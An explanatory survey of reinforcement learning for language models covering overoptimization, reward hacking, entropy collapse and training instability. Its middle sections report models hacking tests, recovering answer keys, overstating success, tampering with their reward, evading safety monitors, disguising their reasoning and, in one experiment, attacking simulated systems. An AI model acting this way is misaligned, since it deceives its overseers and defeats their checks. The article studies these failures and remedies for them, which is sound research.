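The formula also fits methods that learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested it on these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Leaving out the reward model does not remove the problem, because a method that learns from limited preferences still learns their accidental patterns.

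Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy may move at most a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, and the reward comes from $M$ comparisons, the average gain in quality $\Delta$ satisfies:

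$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, $K$, reproduces the early square-root rise that Gao and colleagues saw. The second comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and nothing in the data distinguishes any other answer from an average one. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those $2M$, and the largest of $N$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{2 \log N}$.

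That is very slow, since raising $pM$ from a thousand to a million roughly doubles the logarithm and so increases the possible gain by only about 40%. The bound also implies that a developer should let the policy move only in proportion to the logarithm of the data, because moving further risks overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues checked the rule with a 70-billion-weight gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They selected or reweighted sampled answers rather than running a full reinforcement learning algorithm, so the test is stronger evidence about reward models than about PPO or GRPO.

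Gao and colleagues warned that the law might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model. Their own policies were too weak to do this.

### Rewards that a program checks

RLVR scores answers with a program instead of an estimate of human preferences, but the program is still a proxy if it accepts some wrong answers. For example, code can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted.

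*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) examines the consequences in a small simulated problem where some answers are correct, some are wrong but accepted ("hacked"), and the checker rejects the rest. The outcome depended on the initial share of hacked answers. At 10%, both the checker's reward and true correctness improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell throughout. The 30% case is a problem for developers because early gains in correctness did not guarantee that further training would help.

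In most experiments nobody knows the true reward of an individual rollout, so researchers have to infer hacking from separate tests afterwards. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks about rules that exist as executable code, so both the outcome and the reasoning can be scored exactly. The experiments compare this exact reward with seven versions that each have a fault at one stage of the scoring. In every replication, models with 4 billion weights earned less true reward when trained on one over-lenient version than when trained on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most replications. A second lenient version lowered true reward even further.

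Many rewards fall between a programmatic check and human judgment. With a rubric, for example, a second model decides whether an answer meets each criterion on a list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two such judges on medical and scientific questions. The weaker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of criteria, and the stronger, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. Under the weaker judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's score rose much less and then leveled off. The stronger judge reduced the gap, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit.

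How robust a reward is depends on what the judge is asked, as well as on how good the judge is. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first tried two versions of a reward that scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Asking a judge which of two investigations of the same model was better gave a more robust reward. They also had to include models without hidden bad behavior, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. After these changes, its audit quality reached 72.7, slightly above the 68.0 of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

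### How often current models do it

Recent measurements show that the behavior is common in finished models, too. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects several of them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They come from Anthropic, METR, the coding-software company Cursor and the research group Transluce:

| Measured by | Setting | Result |
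|---|---|---|
| METR, February–March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of the MirrorCode tasks | Attempted to hack in about 80% of attempts |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 on the web-research test BrowseComp | 18 documented attempts to recover the answer key, 2 of them successful |
| Cursor, June 2026 | 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at the programming test SWE-bench Pro | 63% of successful solutions copied a known fix |
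| Transluce, August 2026 | Real coding sessions with users | Severe cheating in nearly 2% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. METR counted attempts, Cursor counted only successes (with another model as the judge), and Transluce counted sessions with ordinary users, where the "cheating" was mostly overstating success or weakening a review process. Test suites also tend to be hard, and Rogero cites findings that models that behave well on standard tasks may start to hack on harder variants. So 80% on MirrorCode does not mean that users should expect cheating 80% of the time. But even 2% of everyday sessions is a lot for software that people use to change important code.

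Asking models not to cheat has helped little. In a 2025 METR test, the rate of cheating was 80% with the original prompt, 80% after a request not to cheat and 70% after a request not to "reward hack". It was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer would have intended. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

It is less clear whether more capable models hack more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark of coding tasks, shows the same trend except in Claude models, while *SpecBench*, another benchmark, shows less hacking in more capable models. Rogero is more confident that the hacks are becoming more sophisticated. Hacking doesn't strictly require reinforcement learning, either. Rogero describes an earlier case in which a network trained on labeled X-rays detected pneumonia partly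 by recognizing scans from hospitals where it was common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how hard this is to control in a large training run. In February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model wrote these notes on tasks that did not. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding large numbers of disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from before it learned these habits, changed the tasks and resumed training.

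Models now train on a large collection of environments, each with a task, a workspace and a way to score the result. The underlying problem was that by spring Anthropic was creating environments faster than its reviewers could check them. It also discovered that rewards in some runs had accidentally depended on the model's private reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could train a model to hide its thinking.

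In April, Anthropic therefore froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the surrounding software and review process, and the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. They flagged over 10% of the environments in use, a figure that includes broken tasks and faulty configuration as well as reward hacking. The process still missed some problems. Anthropic says that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms.

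### What makes a trait more common?

The overoptimization law describes only a total score, so it cannot explain why training favors one particular habit, such as the notes to the reviewer, over another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for studying this called trait selection decomposition. It measures the training pressures that change how often a trait appears, where a trait is any property that a model's behavior can have more or less often. Apollo Research tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and hopes that such measurements will replace some of the qualitative argument about why misaligned traits spread. A developer who knew which pressure was responsible for a trait could remove that pressure and leave the rest of the training alone.

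A simplified case, familiar from evolutionary theory, shows how one such pressure works. Let a share $q$ of rollouts have some trait. Their average reward is $r_1$, and the average reward of the others is $r_0$. In an idealized policy that can adjust every answer independently, let each answer's probability grow at a rate equal to its advantage. The share then changes as:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = q\,(1 - q)\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

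A trait spreads whenever rollouts that have it score higher than those that don't. The equation has no term for whether the developer wanted the trait, or whether the trait caused the higher score. A harmless verbal tic, for example, can spread because it tends to occur in good answers.

A hack that is much rarer at the start takes only moderately longer to spread. Under this equation, the log-odds of the trait, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, rise at the constant rate $r_1 - r_0$. With a reward gap of 0.6, a hack that begins in 1% of rollouts reaches 99% after about 15 units of training time. One that begins in 0.01% takes about 23 units, roughly 50% longer. The policy must sample the hack before training can reinforce it, but large runs generate many rollouts. DeepSeek's run for R1-Zero generated 512 per update, enough to produce a one-in-ten-thousand behavior about once every 20 updates on average.

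Real networks can't adjust each answer independently, because the same weights produce all of them. An update on one task also changes behavior on others, so a habit learned on tasks with a reviewer could appear on tasks without one.

This also suggests why the most worrying trait might be a general one. A model that reasons about what the grader will reward could earn extra reward in hundreds of environments, while a trick that fools one checker earns it in only one. *Physics of RL* explores this idea, known as reward-seeking, in a mathematical toy model. There, training favors reward-seeking reasoning more strongly as the tasks become more varied, and enough variety can make up for almost any initial rarity of that reasoning.

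The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues, in work by Apollo Research and OpenAI that Rogero describes, taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that the grader liked one thing and that users or developers liked another. The model favored what the grader liked, and did so more as reinforcement learning progressed. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with versions available from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that RLVR can produce reward-seeking without always doing so.

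### Does hacking during training cause worse behavior?

Two experiments at Anthropic suggest that the damage from reward hacking can spread far beyond cheating on coding tests, which alone would mainly waste computation.

The first is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025. They had a model learn to reward hack during reinforcement learning, then examined its behavior elsewhere. By Rogero's account, learning to hack drastically raised the rates of deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Later training with RLHF removed the behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only by chatting with it could have concluded that the problem was gone.

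Anthropic ran the second experiment on a larger scale in 2026. Researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. They wanted to show what an ordinary run might produce without the company's quality controls. They then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some drawing on real security incidents from the summer, with another model generating the results of every action.

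The trained model strongly pursued high scores, even when this meant doing harm. It attacked simulated computer systems, both its own developer's and other people's. It tampered with its own reward, repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring, and gave dangerous advice about biological weapons when a grader rewarded such advice. Before this training, the same model never carried out an unauthorized attack, and none of the public Claude models that Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree.

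The model appeared aligned in evaluations with no obvious grader and no reward for misconduct. Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, the researchers found no evidence that the model sabotaged safety research. They also saw no sign that it sought to preserve itself or gain reward beyond the current task. It seems to have pursued a high score and little else. That makes it less alarming than a model with long-term plans, but its misbehavior is also hard to detect, because most standard alignment tests lack the kind of grader that triggers it.

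The comparison with the starting model shows that this training produced the behavior, but not how much was due to the hackable rewards and how much to the extra reinforcement learning itself. The public models had also been through reinforcement learning without becoming nearly as bad, which is some evidence that the hackable rewards mattered. The 80 environments were a worst case, chosen because all of them were flawed. Anthropic suspects that leftover flaws in its real environments contributed to the summer's incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security tests, but it does not consider those flaws the only cause.

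The same research tested alignment training environments, which are meant to teach good conduct directly, and found that they could substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward-seeking. This is consistent with the way reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, including restraint if some tasks reward it.

### Changing what the model learns from a hack

The obvious remedy is to repair the environments, and Rogero finds general agreement that this reduces hacking. But developers can't find every flaw, so they can also use KL penalties to try to limit how far the policy moves, or demonstrations to try to give it better examples. With inoculation prompting, developers accept that some hacks will succeed and try to change how those hacks affect the model.

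The method is to tell the model in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable. If the model then hacks, its instructions allow it, so the update doesn't reinforce the habit of defying instructions. Developers can still see where their rewards are weak. According to Rogero, this did more to prevent the wider misbehavior than the RLHF that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried.

Researchers don't fully understand why inoculation prompting works. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that it lets aligned motivations do nearly as well in training as any others. In terms of the equation above, an obedient model that has permission to hack can get almost as much reward as a model that seeks only reward, so $r_1 - r_0$ is close to zero and training selects only weakly between them. But the method has known gaps. *Conditional Misalignment*, an April 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues,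 argues that common interventions can leave misalignment in place until something in the context triggers it. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting only as one defense among several.

A more serious drawback of penalizing the hacks a monitor detects is that training then favors hacks the monitor misses, because their reward is unchanged. Rogero cites work in which models penalized for what they wrote in their reasoning learned to disguise it and kept hacking. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose GRAFT, a method that directs the updates from detected hacks into a separate set of weights, which the developers delete after training. In their experiments, this could prevent even hacks the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. So far they have tested it only on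 small models with simple monitors.

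## Why does the model's output lose its variety?

Reinforcement learning gives a model no reason to keep more than one good answer, because a policy that always gives the same correct answer earns full reward. Some loss of entropy is therefore a normal result of training. The loss is harmful when the policy can no longer produce correct answers that it may need later, or when its rollouts become so alike that GRPO has no differences to learn from. Researchers agree that entropy usually falls fast in RL alone, but they disagree about why it falls and how much this matters.

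### One answer is enough

The objective $J$ is the average reward, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This average can't exceed the highest reward, so a policy that always gives one highest-scoring answer is optimal. If two answers tie for the highest reward, splitting the probability evenly between them earns the same average reward as always giving just one of them. Which policy results therefore depends on the course of training.

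A KL penalty changes the optimum. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With the penalty, two answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model $\pi_0$. But if the penalty is weak, it protects variety only among answers with exactly equal rewards. With $\beta = 0.001$, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

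### How an early lead grows

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. Each earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0. The policy initially gives A and B a probability of 15% each. In the first group of 8 rollouts, A happens to appear twice and B not at all, so GRPO raises the probability of A but does not directly raise that of B. The next group is then more likely to contain A. Say a few rounds like this leave A at 20% and B at 10%.

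From here A needs no more luck, according to Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They model the policy as a softmax over complete answers: each answer has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If $p$ is an answer's probability and $a$ its advantage, the average policy-gradient update gives:

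$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = p_A a_A - p_B a_B$$

Each advantage is multiplied by a probability because a common answer turns up in more rollouts and so gets more pushes. A and B have the same advantage, which is 1 minus the average reward, or simply the share of wrong answers. The right-hand side is therefore $(p_A - p_B)\,p_{\text{wrong}}$, which is positive whenever A is ahead. Solving the equations from 20% and 10% gives:

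| Total correct | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| 90% | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| 99% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 14 |
| 99.9% | 97.6% | 2.3% | 43 |

B's probability rises at first, because both correct answers gain probability from the wrong ones, and then it falls. Sinha and colleagues say the ratio grows exponentially, but that overstates the growth when the answers have equal rewards. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, and it would stop if every answer were right. Getting from 99% to 99.9% takes several times as long as all the training before it.

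They also ran a small experiment on a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both early on, but eventually went to the easier one nearly 100% of the time, even with an entropy bonus.

### Can noise do the same?

But the argument depends on the kind of update. Under the idealized rule for how traits spread, where each answer's probability grows at a rate equal to its advantage, A and B would keep their ratio of 2 to 1 forever. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove that an ideal update that stays close to the current policy also multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor. They think much of the collapse comes from accumulated noise in real updates.

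A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B has an entropy of 0.693. If noise in the next update moves the split to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance, the average split stays even, but the entropy falls to 0.673 either way. The following update starts from the new split, so these drops in entropy tend to build up. Biologists call the same process genetic drift, in which a small population can lose a gene variant by chance alone.

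Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls in this way if the updates average zero and entropy is a concave function of the weights along each update, though individual updates can still raise it. Their theory predicts an average fall, through rare but large drops, even when every rollout gets a reward of −1, which should spread the probability out because it penalizes common answers most often. Their experiment with this reward showed such drops. In their tests of ordinary reinforcement learning, entropy fell less when they subtracted the average reward.

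### The covariance mechanism

The best-known account works at the level of single tokens. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive how one small update of size $\eta$ changes the entropy $H$ at a given point in the text:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\left(\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}),\ A(v)\right)$$

Here $A(v)$ is the advantage of choosing token $v$. This version is for the "natural" policy gradient, and the version for the ordinary policy gradient multiplies $A(v)$ by the token's probability. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, which happens when the tokens that are already more probable also lead to more reward.

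For example, suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the likely token leads to a correct answer and the other doesn't, their advantages are +0.1 and −0.9, the covariance is about +0.20, and the update lowers entropy. If the rare token is the right one, the covariance is about −0.20 and the update raises entropy. A capable model is usually right when it is confident, so the first case is more common.

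The derivation assumes that each token has its own independent score in each situation, which isn't true of a neural network. Even so, when Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the measured covariance closely followed the fall in entropy. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy problems than on hard ones. A few tokens accounted for most of it. At the first step, the average covariance was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65.

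This account is compatible with the other two. The formula gives the change from one update, and the noise argument concerns the average effect of many updates. Sinha and colleagues look at whole answers, and a policy can lose an answer while its token entropy remains high.

### Does entropy put a ceiling on reward?

Cui and colleagues applied RL alone to 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeekMath families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and coding tasks without a KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates, and the last two thirds of training added very little.

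Accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ followed a simple curve in every run:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches $b - a$, and the policy has no randomness left to trade for reward. With the made-up values $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, the curve runs like this:

| Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
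| 0.1 | 48% |
| 0 | 50% (ceiling) |

The curve, fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs, predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Three different reinforcement learning algorithms gave the same curve.

But a good fit doesn't establish that falling entropy limits accuracy. Rising accuracy could lower entropy instead, and Huang and colleagues show how. If a share $\rho$ of rollouts is correct, the entropy of whole answers splits exactly into three parts:

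$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^{+} + (1-\rho) H^{-}$$

The entropy of a model's output is $\rho H^{+} + (1-\rho)H^{-} + h(\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the model's accuracy, $H^{+}$ is the entropy among correct answers, and $H^{-}$ is the entropy among wrong ones. The last term, $h(\rho)$, is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be correct, and it never exceeds 0.69 nats. The measured $H^{-}$ was usually several times larger than $H^{+}$, since there are more ways to be wrong. Suppose $H^{+}$ is 20 and $H^{-}$ is 60. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% then cuts total entropy from 52.5 to 28.5, even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

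So part of the curve may only reflect that the model has stopped making mistakes. Cui and colleagues attribute the ceiling to how entropy behaves in these runs, not to reinforcement learning itself, and they note that other models, and runs that include off-policy data, show different patterns.

### How clipping holds back rare tokens

Some of the loss comes from a safety feature. GRPO inherits from PPO the habit of making several updates from one batch of rollouts. To keep the policy near the one that wrote them, it compares each token's current probability with its probability at sampling time. Calling this ratio $\rho_t$, it maximizes:

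$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)$$

Once the ratio for a token with a positive advantage passes $1+\varepsilon$, the token gets no further push from that batch. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 gets pushes only up to 0.012. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, so clipping never restricts it, because no probability can exceed 1. *DAPO* found that the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

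DAPO's remedy, "Clip-Higher", raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. A rare but useful token that hits the upper limit in every batch now needs about 16 batches to rise from 1% probability to 50%, instead of 22. The team left the lower limit alone because loosening it would let updates push the probability of rare tokens down to zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipping at the lower limit makes the output more varied, while clipping at the upper limit makes it less varied.

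The change visibly raised entropy, but it was a modest part of the recipe's success. Ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on AIME 2024, and the full recipe scored 50%. Clip-Higher took the score from 36% to 38%. The largest step, 8 points, came from replacing prompts on which every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed. (The team added the changes one after another, so a different order might have divided the credit differently.)

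Clipping matters only when developers reuse a batch. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that making more updates per batch greatly speeds up the loss of variety and generally lowers test scores. Larger batches and groups made little difference.

### Restraining a few tokens

Since a tiny share of tokens has most of the covariance, Cui and colleagues tried restraining only those. Clip-Cov picks 0.02% of tokens at random from among those with high covariance and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov finds the tokens with the highest covariance, at most 0.2% of the total, and penalizes them for moving away from the policy that produced the rollout. The averages below cover seven mathematics benchmarks:

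| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, average | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 16.2% |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% | 22.3% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 22.7% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 30.8% |

Both methods did better on average than Clip-Higher, which helped early in training and then became unstable. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than plain GRPO did. The gains were largest for the bigger model on the hardest problems, perhaps because that model had more good alternatives to explore.

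*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several of these methods on models with 3 and 7 billion weights and found no ranking that held across sizes and measures. In its 7-billion-weight run with Clip-Cov, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. The answers ran to the length limit, and almost none gave a final result in the required format. Because nearly every rollout failed, the model had little reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov's occasional interventions did not restore that reward.

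### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Older work in reinforcement learning often adds an entropy bonus to the objective, but the right size for this bonus is hard to find in language models. Cui and colleagues found that coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect and that 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. One likely reason is that the bonus doesn't distinguish sensible alternatives from nonsense. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the easiest way to raise entropy may be to spread probability over thousands of tokens that make no sense in context.

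Adaptive versions adjust the bonus during training, for instance by switching it on only when entropy falls below a target. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) compared GRPO, a fixed bonus and an adaptive method called AEnt. After about 175 steps GRPO had lost most of its entropy, and the fixed bonus made entropy swing wildly. Test scores leveled off in both runs at about the same point, but kept rising with AEnt. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found an adaptive bonus effective, though it requires a carefully chosen target.

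An ordinary KL penalty stabilized entropy in the experiments of Cui and colleagues, but it lowered accuracy. The penalty applies even when the policy moves from wrong answers to right ones, so Huang and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty that applies only to changes within the set of correct answers. Suppose the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to produce one correct rollout and twice as likely to produce another. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.39 and 0.69, which average 1.04. The conditional penalty subtracts that average, so it penalizes the first rollout by 0.35 and rewards the second by 0.35, whereas an ordinary penalty would penalize both.

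The test used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the MATH dataset. At suitable strengths, the two penalties preserved about the same variety among correct answers, but the conditional penalty allowed higher accuracy. The conditional penalty has had only this small-scale test, but it targets the harmful part of the collapse more precisely than a general entropy bonus does.

### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues instead change the reward, dividing it by the answer's frequency in the group. Suppose a group of 8 rollouts contains correct answer A three times, correct answer B once and four wrong answers. A's frequency is 3/8, so each A rollout earns $1 \div (3/8) \approx 2.67$. B's frequency is 1/8, so the single B rollout earns 8. Each answer now earns a total of 8. After GRPO's usual normalization, each A rollout has an advantage of about +0.26 and the B rollout has about +2.32, so the update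 mainly raises the probability of B, the rarer correct answer.

In the idealized model, the stable policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward. Correct answers with equal rewards are therefore equally likely. But an answer that earns half the reward of a perfect one is still half as likely, which is a poor outcome if users want the best answer every time.

The method, IPS-GRPO, did very well on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have a known set of valid answers. The scores give the share of valid answers that the trained model's samples covered:

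| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Reconstructing 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs for genetic data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

In a drug-discovery task, it found 7,371 distinct high-scoring molecules with a fixed budget, compared with 5,695 for an established method. These tasks aim for variety, and software can check whether two answers are the same. An ordinary mathematics problem has one correct result, so all correct rollouts count as the same answer, and the scaling would not preserve different ways of reaching it. Even on the grid, the policy kept both end points but settled on only a few of the paths to each.

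### When entropy rises too far

Entropy can also explode, sometimes because of a remedy for collapse, until the policy chooses tokens almost at random. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30. The next two versions overcorrected, and entropy exploded. Clip-Higher alone didn't fix this, and the swings in entropy died down only when Verma used Clip-Cov.

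The way GRPO averages its loss is another cause. It gives every rollout equal weight, so a token in a rollout of 10,000 tokens counts a tenth as much as one in a rollout of 1,000. The DAPO team found that very long rollouts often contained gibberish and repetition. Training penalized these too weakly, and both entropy and length grew. Weighting all tokens equally made the growth healthier.

Training on random rewards can raise or lower entropy. When Clay and colleagues trained versions of OLMo 3 this way on 10,000 prompts covering mixed subjects, entropy rose. In the version that had been through SFT, it rose sharply around step 400, as scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed. With only 100 mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics dropped from 86% to about 32%, while scores for general knowledge and instruction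 following fell by only 2 or 3 points.

Clay and colleagues suggest that random rewards on a broad set of prompts reinforce every kind of response, whereas repeating a few prompts reinforces what the model already tends to write. The noise account doesn't easily explain why entropy rose on the broad set, since random rewards supply little except noise. The theorem of Huang and colleagues holds only if entropy is concave along each update, and a real network may not satisfy that condition. Earlier training delayed the rise in entropy, which began later in the SFT version than in the base model, and later still in a version that was then trained on preferences. Demonstrations seem to have made the model somewhat more resistant to a useless reward, but they didn't prevent the damage.

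### When does lower entropy matter?

Low entropy is harmless if the policy has mainly stopped giving wrong answers and users need only one good one. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% on MATH500. The choice between two other models, DAPO and KL-Cov, depends on how many answers users will sample. DAPO had the best score for a single answer, 77.2%, but KL-Cov did better on pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct, with 94.0% against DAPO's 92.6%.

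Losing variety among correct answers does more harm when the problems change, because a new problem may require a method that the policy rarely needed in training. Huang and colleagues found that models trained without a KL penalty were more accurate on problems similar to their training data, but collapsed severely on a much harder set.

Collapse stops learning altogether when it removes the differences in score within groups. If a policy solves every training problem half the time, more than 99% of its groups of 8 rollouts will contain both successes and failures, which GRPO needs in order to learn. If a policy instead solves half the problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average accuracy is the same, but only about 8% of its groups are mixed. Further training then mostly repeats answers that have already been scored, and the policy has almost no chance of finding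 a better method for the problems it fails. Rollouts from another source could supply a better method, and developers of mixed-policy training claim that their approach keeps entropy high for this reason.

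## Why do training runs diverge?

Many runs diverge because of training–inference mismatch, the gap between the probabilities that the sampling software and the training software compute for the same tokens. The gap starts tiny, but updates can enlarge it until the policy collapses. Several remedies are effective, and none involves demonstrations.

### What a diverging run looks like

A faulty reward or a badly chosen setting can also cause a collapse, so it helps to compare runs that differ only in the mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) does this by training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-weight model, on mathematics with each of two sampling programs. One is vLLM, a standard program, and the other is VeXact, which was built for the paper and whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit.

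The vLLM run improved for 280 steps and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The gradient norm, which measures the size of the proposed update, was abnormal at the same time. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

The warning signs aren't always so clear. In a GRPO run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero by about step 1,665. The usual estimates of how far each update moved the policy stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, even as the reward fell, and the gradient norm jumped only late in the run. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93.

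Comparing the two programs' probabilities directly is more informative. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines a run that crashed at step 60. By then, the two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mismatch grew before every collapse in its experiments. In the worst cases, one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it one near 0, even though their weights were identical.

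Going back to an earlier saved version of the model may not fix a collapsed run. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that collapse was often irreversible, even when they did this and carefully retuned the settings.

### Why the probabilities differ

Developers use separate programs for sampling and training because the two jobs are different. Programs such as vLLM and SGLang write answers quickly, one token at a time. Programs such as FSDP and Megatron process a finished answer in parallel and compute the gradient. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, and a computer rounds after each addition.

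*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) shows how rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In a 4-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down. The formats used for training are much more precise, but a large model performs billions of such operations for each token.

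Nominally on-policy data is therefore slightly off-policy. It becomes more so when developers make several updates from one batch or keep sampling while the trainer works, because some rollouts then come from older weights. GRPO's clipping limits the effect of this staleness, but it normally compares two probabilities from the trainer, so it doesn't detect a difference between the trainer and the sampler.

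### How small errors multiply

In principle, importance sampling corrects the mismatch exactly. Write $\pi$ for the trainer's policy and $\mu$ for the sampler's. For any quantity $f(y)$, including the terms of the policy gradient:

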